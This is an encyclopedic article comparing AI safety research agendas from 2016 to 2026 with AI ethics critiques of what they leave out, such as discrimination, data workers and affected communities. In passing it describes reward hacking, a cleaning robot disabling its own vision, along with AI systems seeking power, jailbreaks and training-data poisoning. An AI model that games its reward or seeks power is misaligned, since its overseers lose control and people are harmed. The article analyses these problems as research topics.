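# AI ethics critiques of what AI safety problem lists cover

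## Safety problem lists and the researchers who criticise them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The field has no agreed set of problems to work on, and since 2016 groups of machine-learning researchers have tried to provide one. A safety problem list is a paper or report that sets out which open problems AI safety researchers should work on, whether it is called a roadmap, an agenda, a survey or a consensus statement. Researchers who study discrimination, accountability and labour in AI object that these lists neglect harms AI systems already cause, the workers who produce the training data, the people on whom institutions use the systems, and views from outside the West.

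The usual starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which describes five research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, proposed four broader areas, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, named 18 challenges for the systems behind chatbots. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to work on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and a second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both documents draw on a government-backed survey of AI risks, whose latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio,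 Clare and colleagues.

Later lists are based on earlier ones. A committee of eight drafted the 2025 consensus by combining the International AI Safety Report with about a dozen existing research agendas, then sent the draft to all participants for comment. A problem absent from all those agendas could be added only through the comments.

### What people use the lists for

Students use problem lists to find a topic. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers, and they scoped each of their more than 200 questions to be about the size of a dissertation. Funders use lists to invite applications. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy drew up its own list of technical research areas with its advisers, and in 2025 it expected to spend roughly $40 million on proposals over five months.

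The headings of a list can also appear in benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items with a score, which developers use to compare models, and *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how leaderboards encourage them to compete. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave prizes for new safety benchmarks under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The first three are also headings in the 2021 list, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, works at the Center. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly one hundred entries and eight winners, who shared $250,000. The winning benchmarks test, for example, hacking skill, resistance to malicious instructions and understanding of biological laboratory protocols. None of them is about discrimination, privacy or the treatment of workers. The announcement does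 not describe the losing entries, so it is hard to say whether the headings explain this.

The newest documents are written partly for governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a guide that regroups its research topics under seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, to help with research funding, technical standards and international coordination. An official who works from the guide has no prompt to fund a topic that has no heading in it.

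### AI ethics research

AI ethics research studies the harms AI systems do to people and groups, and centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and labour. It grew out of studies of systems already in use. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) trace the fairness branch to data-mining researchers who began to worry about bias in the 2000s, legal arguments about discrimination, and investigations from outside computer science. The best known of these investigations is *Machine Bias*, published by the American newsroom ProPublica in the same year as the first safety list. Its reporters showed racial inequalities in the risk scores courts used to decide whom to hold before trial.

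The main AI ethics conference, FAccT, grew out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, and Andrus and colleagues date its founding to 2017. The other main venue is AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that two scientific associations run jointly. When Andrus and colleagues wrote, AI safety researchers had no independent conference and met at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences.

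In much of the fairness work, researchers defined fairness mathematically, as a condition that a model must meet, such as treating similar people similarly or having equal error rates across groups. Some of these conditions cannot hold at the same time, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics. Researchers also came to discuss cases, such as police use of facial recognition, in which the right decision may be to have no system at all.

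Critics of AI safety problem lists often use the word "sociotechnical". Treating a system as sociotechnical means looking at the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. For example, a pretrial risk score's effect on a defendant depends on the arrest records the model learned from, how much weight the judge gives the score, and whether the defendant can contest it. Making the model more accurate does not by itself change how the judge uses the score or whether the defendant can contest it.

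The critiques repeatedly discuss data workers and affected communities. Companies pay data workers to label, rate, write or moderate the material used to train and test AI systems. For example, a data worker may read violent passages all day and tag them so that a chatbot's filter can learn to block them. An affected community is a group of people who bear the effects of a system, whether or not they use it, such as the residents of a district where police run facial recognition on street cameras, most of whom will never see the software.

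### More than two camps

Researchers do not divide neatly into two opposed camps, one concerned with present-day harm and the other with catastrophic risk. Present-day harm is harm that AI systems in use or in production have already done, such as discrimination, privacy loss or exploited labour. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI.

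In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) challenge the idea that views on AI divide into two opposing camps. They begin with an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers responded that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored the harm the industry was already doing to people. The press and social media turned the dispute into a contest between "ethics" and "safety".

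Some of the disagreement is real, and Bristow and colleagues do not deny it. People near the ethics stereotype mostly think an uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, while people near the safety stereotype think somebody will eventually build one if the technology keeps developing. Their values also differ. The safety side leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics side leans towards first helping those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

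But people also disagree about many other questions, such as whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether AI will soon do most paid work, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. A person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others. Someone who distrusts the companies and also fears loss of control belongs to neither camp. Bristow and colleagues add groups that the two-camp picture leaves out, such as security professionals, open-source developers and people in the majority world (the countries where most of humanity lives). They also find common ground, including support for regulation and a worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse once they are built into the technology.

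Bristow and colleagues' essay shows that mixed positions exist and make sense, but it does not count how many people hold them. Their suggestion that only a minority reject any bridge between the camps is therefore an impression. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every attribution.

The history of the lists fits a division into several fields better than a division into two. Andrus and colleagues distinguish three research fields by the danger each addresses: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and physical accidents for the engineering of robots and other machines that work around people. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 list, does not fit neatly into this scheme. Despite its title, its subject is accidents and its running example is an office-cleaning robot. Amodei and colleagues write that people can discuss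 the problem productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

### Four complaints

Critics make four different complaints about the lists and tend to make them together. Those who objected to the 2023 letter said that it gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded existing harms. These are separate complaints about emphasis and omission, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

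Critics who complain about a list's coverage object that it leaves out a harm. Fairness, for example, is not among the five problems in the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues, although they declare strong support for work on fairness in their introduction and give it a single line near the end, among related topics, between privacy and security. A safety problem list need not leave out such harms. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists unequal social impacts alongside unreliable systems and systems that develop harmful goals.

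Critics who complain about framing accept that a harm is on the list but object that its entry describes it only as a fault of the model. Anwar and colleagues put bias under a heading about untrustworthy systems, next to inconsistent performance. They discuss crowdworkers, who are data workers hired online by the task, under a heading about unreliable evaluation. The problem stated there is that crowdworkers' judgements are fallible, and the entry does not cover how the work affects them. However, Anwar and colleagues also include entries on employment and inequality and call every large language model a sociotechnical system, so the complaint applies to particular entries rather than the whole document.

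The complaint about participation is that the people who bear the harms had no part in writing the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names its contributors, nearly all with an affiliation. They come from universities, AI companies, government bodies and civil society, and the meeting drew participants from 13 countries. No trade union or data workers' association is among the affiliations. However, an affiliation is a rough guide to what a person will speak up for. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, contributed to both editions. A narrow group of authors also doesn't prove that the list has gaps, since a few well-informed people may cover everything, including problems a large assembly might miss. Some critics would answer that exclusion is wrong in itself, whatever the list contains.

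The complaint about priority is that a list includes a harm but ranks it too low. Hendrycks and colleagues define their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" (long-tail risks are rare events with extreme effects). The definition is broad enough to include discrimination, but the emphasis gives everyday harms lower priority.

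Some papers openly rank safety problems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has a table that gives each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how readily work on it leads to progress). Making models resist deliberate attack gets three dots for importance and one for neglectedness. "Power aversion", the problem of building systems that do not seek power, gets three for both. The paper calls the table a rough sketch, and its purpose is to estimate where additional work would do the most good. A harm can score low on such a scale either because many people already study it or because the researchers who made the ranking think it minor, so a critic has to find out which reason applies.

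### Omission or definition

The critics may have found real omissions, or they may mean something else by "safety". Bristow and colleagues borrow a useful distinction from the philosopher John Rawls between a concept, such as justice, and conceptions of it, which are detailed accounts of what the concept requires. People can share a concept and hold different conceptions of it. Nearly everyone in this dispute shares the concept of safe AI, but they may differ over whether a biased hiring decision or the underpayment of a data worker counts as a safety problem.

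In their 2016 list, Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real AI system, and they name badly curated training data as one of the causes. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its past decisions and the model learns to reject women. The designers did not intend that, the rejected applicants are worse off, and the training data were at fault. A critic can argue that the definition covers this case. If so, its absence from the five problems is an omission by the list's own standard, meaning that the stated definition or purpose would require the missing item. Amodei and colleagues can reply that they regarded fairness as a neighbouring topic that overlapped with theirs and that other researchers were already working on.

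The data worker who reads violent passages all day is a harder case for the critic. If the filter trained on those labels works as its designers hoped, there has been no accident in the 2016 sense, however badly the worker has fared. The critic and a defender of the list can agree on every fact, including that the list omits this harm, and still disagree on whether it counts as a safety problem. Better evidence about the worker's condition would not settle this difference of definition, because the critic also has to show why a safety list should cover harm done in making a system as well as harm the system does.

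## What the lists include, leave out and say about their scope

A missing harm is an omission by a list's own standard only if it falls within the list's stated scope. That scope is usually set in the opening pages, which define the subject and often name topics left to other researchers. The 2016, 2020 and 2021 lists all openly exclude fairness or social issues, so a critic who points out that gap is repeating a stated exclusion. A critic learns more by checking whether a list's contents match its definition and how its writers chose which problems to include.

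### How the writers define their subject

Amodei and colleagues present accidents as "another class of problem", separate from privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. They sort accidents into five problems according to where the design went wrong, and illustrate each with a cleaning robot.

A designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong objective. The robot may then knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. For example, the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a lost phone, but asking a person about every object on the floor would be impractical (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the robot may try something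 disastrous while it learns, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). It may also behave on a factory floor as it learned to in an office, which could be dangerous (distributional shift).

In all five cases, the system does something its designer would not have wanted. None of them covers an employer who buys facial recognition to watch staff and gets a system that works as intended. The discussion of side effects comes closest to the critics' concerns. Amodei and colleagues write that the real aim is to avoid negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction, and that an agent should ideally understand everyone else and avoid harming their interests. That aim would cover an affected community, but the methods they propose are technical, such as penalising the agent for changing its surroundings or making it uncertain about its goal so that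 it avoids large effects.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose the narrowest subject of the lists. They examine what each of 29 research directions could do to prevent human extinction. In the preface they write that "we also neglect many non-existential safety and social issues surrounding AI systems", and add that this is not a judgement of how important those issues are. They chose extinction because nearly everyone agrees that human survival matters and because it is a relatively concrete outcome to discuss.

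Critch and Krueger also write that ethical problems of fairness, accountability and transparency often pose no direct threat to people's bodies or property, so researchers do not often count them as safety problems. If AI systems come to have much more influence on the world, they argue, the same problems could become matters of survival, much as badly governed institutions can endanger the public today. ARCHES gives the economic displacement of humans its own heading, but lists it among the "hazardous social conditions" that could lead to extinction. It covers job losses only as a possible step towards that outcome, so the harm to workers who lose their jobs today is outside its scope.

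In the preface, Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed extinction risk at length. At the time, someone worried about extinction could have made the same complaint about coverage that AI ethics researchers make. The 2016 list included little about either fairness or extinction, so it did not leave out fairness to make room for extinction.

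Hendrycks and colleagues organised the 2021 list into four areas. Robustness research aims to build models that withstand attacks and highly unusual events, and monitoring research aims to detect misuse and hidden behaviour. Alignment research aims to give models goals that reflect human values. The fourth area, systemic safety, uses machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by governments. Near the end, Hendrycks and colleagues name policy, privacy, fairness and ethics as separate fields and write, "We strongly support research on these related areas."

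The 2024 list defines safety more broadly. Anwar and colleagues call a system safe to the extent that it is "unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms". This covers how people deploy and use a system as well as its technical properties, and it sets no test for what counts as a harm. They note that the definition leaves out intentional harm, but one of the list's 18 challenges is the malicious use of language models, with sections on surveillance, censorship and warfare.

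Both Singapore documents cover only technical research on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states, "We limit our discussion to technical AI safety research", and excludes research on AI policy. It adds that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. Both documents also focus on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* specifies that this puts narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, out of scope.

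The second limit excludes many of the best-known cases in AI ethics research, such as pretrial risk scores, hiring models trained on one company's past decisions and facial recognition systems, because these are all narrow systems. Their absence from the Singapore documents follows from the definition and is not evidence of how the contributors rank discrimination. But if an employer asks a chatbot to sort job applications and it marks down women, a general-purpose system has done the harm, and a critic can fairly ask which research topic deals with it.

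### Where seven kinds of harm and concern appear

The table compares five of the lists on seven topics that critics raise. "Heading" means the writers gave the topic its own titled section, and "mention" means they name it without one. "Not listed" means the topic has no such section and does not appear in the introduction, scope statement or account of which harms to study. Critch and Krueger are not in the table because they set aside social issues as a group.

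| Topic | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Mention | Mention | Heading | Mention, as inequality | Mention, as inequality |
| Privacy | Mention | Mention | Heading | Mention | Mention |
| Labour-market effects | Mention, as economics | Mention | Heading | Mention | Mention |
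| Data workers | Not listed | Not listed | Heading, as a source of error | Not listed | Not listed |
| Environmental cost of AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Participation of affected people | Not listed | Not listed | Mention | Mention | Mention |
| Languages or regions outside the West | Not listed | Not listed | Heading | Mention | Mention |

A mark records only that a topic is present, not how well the writers treat it, and some of the mentions are very thin.

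Hendrycks and colleagues include fairness in their 2021 list in two ways. They name it as a neighbouring field, and they also name it, with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve, among the values that researchers should teach to machines. Researchers who teach machines these values would be working on a future system's goals. Such work may help, but it is a different project from finding out whether a court's risk score treats Black and white defendants alike. In the 2024 list, Anwar and colleagues describe the harm directly, writing that language models learn harmful representations, often of marginalised groups, which researchers have not yet properly identified or reduced.

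Both Singapore documents treat most social harms as things to measure. They call for field tests, which study a system's effects on people in the real world, and list deepfakes, labour, inequality, market concentration, misinformation, polarisation, privacy, mental health and education as subjects. Measurement is real research and fits sensibly in a list of technical problems. But both documents have whole sections on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), while inequality is only one item in a list of nine. One of their examples of labour research is work published by the AI company Anthropic on how people use its own systems and which occupations those systems affect.

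A safety measure can itself create a harm that critics care about, such as a loss of privacy. The 2025 document proposes that companies monitor their users to catch those with malicious aims. It notes that monitoring might hinder researchers who test systems by attacking them, and that skilled attackers might evade it by using several accounts. It does not discuss there the privacy of ordinary users, whose conversations the companies would also scan, although privacy is on its own list of effects to measure. This gap is therefore closer to an omission by the list's own standard than most of the others in the table.

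The lists barely mention data workers. Anwar and colleagues present crowdworkers once as a source of error, because their judgements are fallible, and once as a possible security risk. The second mention is in a passage on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. There, Anwar and colleagues write that most training data come from untrusted sources, meaning the internet or crowdworkers. The 2025 Singapore document describes safety training as dependent on data labels and rewards, but the passage does not discuss the people who produce them.

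None of the five lists has a heading for the environmental impact of AI. In the 2016 list, "environment" means the surroundings in which a robot or program acts. Hendrycks and colleagues mention pollution, climate change and the destruction of rain forests, but as examples of harm that other technologies and companies have caused by pursuing the wrong goal. That discussion does not cover the electricity or water that AI systems use. None of the lists claims to cover resource use, so this gap mostly reflects what their writers mean by safety. The 2024 list may be an exception, because heavy electricity use could count as an unplanned and undesirable harm, and Anwar and colleagues set no test that would rule it out.

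The 2024 list covers participation most fully, in a section on whose values a language model should follow. Anwar and colleagues describe the people who develop these models as a narrow, homogeneous and privileged group who often choose values without any open process. They cite research in which language models' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In another study, GPT-3's answers on questions such as gun control were closer to dominant American values than to those of other countries. Anwar and colleagues recommend including people whose values developers have neglected, and they warn against "participation washing", in which an organisation stages a consultation without meaning to act on it.

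The 2025 Singapore document proposes a procedural approach to the same problem. It argues that people will always disagree about how an AI system should behave, and that because institutions often settle such disagreements by voting, researchers should develop comparable methods for AI. These passages in both documents are about how a model should behave once it exists. A better way of combining preferences about how facial recognition software behaves would not satisfy residents who do not want it on their street at all.

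The International AI Safety Report, which the Singapore committees worked from, covers more of these topics. The risks in its 2025 edition include bias, labour markets, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2025 consensus document's list of effects to measure includes labour, market concentration and privacy, but leaves out the environment, copyright and the global divide.

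### How the writers chose their problems

A definition limits which problems a list can include, but the writers still have to choose among them. Three groups gave nearly the same reason for their choices. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", Hendrycks and colleagues chose four that were "ready for research", and Anwar and colleagues favoured challenges that were "prime for research" and not speculative.

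This rule is sensible for a document that students use to find a project, but it also favours problems that a person can study with a computer and a benchmark. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. Finding out how a benefits office uses a model's recommendations may take months of interviews, and improving data workers' pay may depend on bargaining or law rather than experiments.

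Anwar and colleagues describe a similar effect elsewhere in AI. They draw on the "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available machines, and suggest that values can prevail in the same way. Developers often say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but in practice they concentrate on helpfulness and harmlessness because honesty takes more resources to evaluate. The same argument applies to problem lists, although Anwar and colleagues do not apply it there. They did take steps against the effect in their own list. They classify five of its 18 challenges as sociotechnical, and these mainly require expertise outside AI, in fields such as sociology, law, anthropology and social work. They write that these challenges would remain even if researchers solved all the technical ones.

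Hendrycks and colleagues add a second rule, concentrating on cases in which more capable systems would probably be less safe or the problem is likely to get harder during the decade. Even a very serious harm would fail this test if it stayed about equally bad while models improved.

They also published a rating of their 12 problems in an appendix. It uses the same three scales as the 2022 paper "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", and the appendix defines what each mark means:

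- **Importance.** One dot means that progress on the problem reduces the risk of catastrophes. Two dots mean that it directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three that those permanent catastrophes are among the more plausible ones.
- **Neglectedness.** One dot means that the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Two dots mean that it gets some attention, or that neighbouring problems already get plenty. Three mean that leading machine-learning conferences consistently publish few papers on it.
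- **Tractability.** One dot means that even a large research effort would probably achieve little for now. Two dots mean that steady progress is likely, and three that a large effort would pay off well and easy gains are available.

Fairness is not among the 12 problems, but the scoring definitions show how it would rate. Even the lowest mark for importance requires a catastrophe, so widespread discrimination that is never catastrophic would earn no dots. Fairness would also lose marks for neglectedness because it already has a research community. The treatment of data workers would probably score very well on neglectedness, since the scale counts papers at machine-learning conferences and most research on working conditions appears elsewhere, but it would still earn no dots for importance. So for present-day harms, the importance scale matters more than the size of the existing research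 community.

The rating is reasonable as advice to a newcomer, who may well add less in a crowded field than in an empty one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if everyone followed it, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded. They also note that a busy field can have neglected parts. For example, many people study deliberate attacks on models, but few study unforeseen kinds of attack. Fairness research could have neglected parts too.

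The rating, or the list built around it, becomes misleading when readers use it as a guide to which harms matter. If a topic was left out because other people already work on it, a student who learns about safety from the list will not find that out.

The same appendix includes an informal definition of risk that would give a different result:

risk = how common the hazard is × how exposed people are to it × how much damage it does

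Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the formula with a wet floor, which is less of a risk if it dries quickly, people heed the warning sign, or those who slip are young and sturdy. By this formula, a moderate harm that reaches millions of people can be a larger risk than a severe harm that reaches a few. A biased hiring model used by thousands of employers could score very high, yet it would get no points on the importance scale. A critic can therefore argue that the list leaves out discrimination even though it can be a large risk by one of the list's own standards. The reply is that its writers announced an emphasis on long-term and rare extreme risks, and the scale follows from that emphasis.

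In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues mark five of their 12 problems as ones whose solution would reduce present "institutional and societal risks". A reader looking for social harms could misread this label, which refers to the risk that society and its institutions fail to act in an informed and prudent way. The table has no column for harm to a particular group of people.

Contributors to the Singapore meetings chose topics by agreement, aiming to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They highlight areas of mutual interest, which are kinds of research that rivals can share with little harm to their own interests. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information. The approach works well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because no company or country gains when someone else's model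 helps a terrorist. It is poorly suited to deciding what AI companies should pay data workers, since the companies and the workers want different things. The list of effects to measure does still include market concentration, an awkward subject for the largest AI companies, several of which had staff at the meetings.

### More present-day harm in 2026

The second Singapore document gave much more space to harms that are already happening. It added societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prepare for and recover from failures and misuse, as a fourth area of research alongside risk assessment, development and control, on the grounds that rising numbers of incidents had shown the limits of prevention.

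Two of the harms they stress are already happening. The first is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The contributors cite an estimate that the number of realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported such manipulation of their own images within a year. The second is psychological harm. Chatbots have played a part in suicides and have sometimes encouraged vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. The priorities include testing mental-health effects in trials that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do.

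The contributors also concede part of the critics' case. They write that current research greatly under-emphasises AI's effects on society, and that studying these effects has to include considering under-represented people, including an estimated 6.8 billion who do not use generative AI. They ask for safety benchmarks that cover many languages.

Their own example shows why non-users are easy to miss. Researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. This method is a quick and inexpensive way to spot harms to users, but it would miss harm to someone who has never used a chatbot, such as a tenant whose landlord relies on one to screen applications.

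Six of the seven areas in the guide for policymakers cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, freely downloadable models, loss of control, child safety and mental health. The priorities in the seventh, "AI agents in the economy", are about making agents reliable and secure enough for businesses to adopt, rather than about workers. Discrimination, privacy and employment have no area of their own.

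The newest list therefore does include some present-day harms. In most of these, an incident has identifiable victims and developers can respond with filters, classifiers or tests. Discrimination usually becomes visible only when somebody compares outcomes across many people, and changing the model may do little about it. That difference may explain the choice of harms, but the guide does not discuss why only some present-day harms have their own area.

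### Who wrote the lists

The earliest lists came from a small group of people. Six people wrote the 2016 list, three at Google Brain and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also wrote the 2021 list with Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini of Google. All these employers are American. Hendrycks had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

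The later lists have many more authors, but some names recur. David Krueger co-wrote ARCHES and is the last-named author of the 2024 list. Stephen Casper was a major contributor to the 2024 list, helped coordinate the writing of the first Singapore document and was a lead writer of the second. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj advised on the 2024 list and sat on both Singapore committees, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

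This kind of overlap makes it easier for one group's blind spots to pass from list to list, but it does not determine what the lists contain. Krueger helped write both the list with the narrowest subject and the one that covers the most social harms, and he and his co-authors chose a different scope each time.

The 2024 list has 42 authors, nearly all at universities and none affiliated with a large AI company. Their institutions are in Europe and North America, apart from Peking University. They include the economist Anton Korinek, the law professor Lilian Edwards and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. This mixture of people may have produced the broader list, but the document also runs to about 100 pages before the references, which left room for topics that a shorter paper would have to drop.

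The criticism that the lists come from the West does not fit the Singapore documents well. Three of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee worked in Singapore or China, as did eight of the 14 members in 2026. The 2026 contributors also include Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme, and an official from India's technology ministry. The affiliations include Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. However, these are influential institutions in countries with strong AI industries, and a senior scientist in Beijing or Singapore has no special claim to speak for a data worker in Nairobi.

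Researchers known for work on AI ethics have taken part in several of these projects, so the organisers did not exclude them. Besides Rumman Chowdhury in Singapore, Deborah Raji, a critic of the way safety researchers classify AI failures, contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson contributed to the 2026 edition. Their influence is harder to judge. The published Singapore documents do not record who asked for a topic, who objected to one, or which requests the writers turned down.

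## Conceptual arguments about what counts as safety

The 2016 list covers accidents, ARCHES covers extinction, and the 2024 list covers almost any unplanned harm. Reading the lists closely cannot settle which scope is right, so philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have argued about what the word "safety" should mean, and about what happens to a harm when researchers and governments label it as something else.

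### Every harm, or only catastrophes

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias and loss of privacy therefore count as safety problems just as much as large cyberattacks do. Including development means that the definition also covers harm that happens before anyone uses a system, and they mention environmental damage and harm to workers who process data as things a safety evaluation might assess.

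They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They find it in forum introductions, in the mission statements of research organisations and in the 2021 list's emphasis on long-term risks. They argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but apply the narrow one at work. Such a researcher might say that safety means preventing harm from AI, but still treat a paper on biased hiring software as belonging to another field.

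The lists provide weaker evidence of this inconsistency than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. They quote the 2016 definition as an example of something like the broad view, but it covers only unintended behaviour that comes from poor design, which leaves out deliberate misuse and anything that happens to workers before the system runs. The 2021 list gives some harms priority without ruling out the rest as safety problems. Both lists explicitly cover a narrower subject than the Safety Conception, so neither states one definition and follows another.

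The Safety Conception does not cover all AI ethics research either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about who may legitimately hold power over people through an AI system, because these are not naturally about reducing harm. They also leave out work on explaining decisions to people simply because they are owed an explanation, and work on justice for people whom a system has already harmed. They do not dismiss this research, since a project can belong to several fields at once. But part of a critique that is mainly about power would still fall outside "safety", even under the broadest definition available.

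### Whether a narrow definition leaves more harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method philosophers call conceptual engineering, asking which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful rather than what the term really means. They judge each candidate definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it would help reduce the harm AI systems do.

On the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to mild and severe harms alike. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training text. A definition tied to future catastrophes would split research on this single cause into two fields. They also reject an Engineering Conception, under which work counts as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering. This conception would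 exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, which has been central to the field.

For the second purpose they imagine three versions of the AI safety community. Each has a rule for choosing research projects and a rule for choosing which experts politicians should consult:

- In the Safe Scenario, projects get priority according to how much harm they are likely to prevent, and experts get a hearing according to how much they know about preventing harm.
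- In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts, for projects and experts alike.
- In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but the projects must use engineering methods and the experts must be engineers.

A community that picks the best projects from the whole range should do at least as well as one that picks from part of it. Suppose a cheap correction to a benefits system would spare thousands of families a wrongful cut in income. The community could fund it under the Safe Scenario, but the Catastrophic Scenario rules it out in advance, however good it is.

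Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the narrow definition encourages gatekeeping. Researchers who experiment on a current model can count their work as safety research only if they argue that future systems will resemble it. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that made this argument would get credit, and in practice that would be the team that already believed in the narrow definition. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

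They consider the objection that catastrophic risks would get less attention in the Safe Scenario. They reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it does not, in which case the Catastrophic Scenario is less safe than the Safe Scenario.

This reply assumes that the community can tell how much harm each project would prevent. Researchers can count the applicants whom a hiring model wrongly rejects, but they have no such count for a loss of control, which has never happened. If funders favour what they can measure, a community without a boundary might neglect rare disasters even where they matter most, and a reserved budget could guard against that. Funders could also give rare disasters too much weight, because assigning extinction even a small probability can make it outweigh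 everything else. The thought experiment cannot show which error real funders are more likely to make.

The argument also rests on how much harm the AI safety community prevents, but the important total is what all researchers prevent together. A fire brigade that also treated heart attacks would save more lives, but a town may be better off with a separate ambulance service. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer this by noting that a discipline's boundaries affect who counts as an expert in public debate. If ministers consult only AI safety researchers, they will neglect the harms that other researchers work on.

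Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to the field as a whole, not to each document within it. Medicine covers every disease, but some medical textbooks cover only the kidney. A broad field of AI safety could include a list that deals only with extinction, provided the list's title and introduction made that clear.

### Older and official meanings

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, examine how the meaning of "safe" has changed, without defending a definition of their own. They start from safety science, which deals with engineered systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. There, a system is commonly called safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms,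 such as effects on mental wellbeing.

On this account, extinction and injustice, the subjects the two sides emphasise, are both later additions to the concept of safety, so neither side can claim the original meaning. Extinction may not belong among the additions, since death is a core concern of traditional safety work and extinction is death on the largest possible scale. Injustice is a clearer departure, because a lender's model that offers worse terms to one district causes no physical injury and damages no equipment. Fearnley and Habli take no view on whether the expansion is progress. A wider concept can draw attention to neglected suffering, but it can also trivialise the worst cases.

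Official documents differ just as much over what counts as safety. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's SB 1047. The Blueprint treats discrimination as part of making systems safe, while the bill was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups work together without agreeing on its exact meaning. This helps explain why both sides can applaud a government programme on "safe AI" and later disagree about what it should fund.

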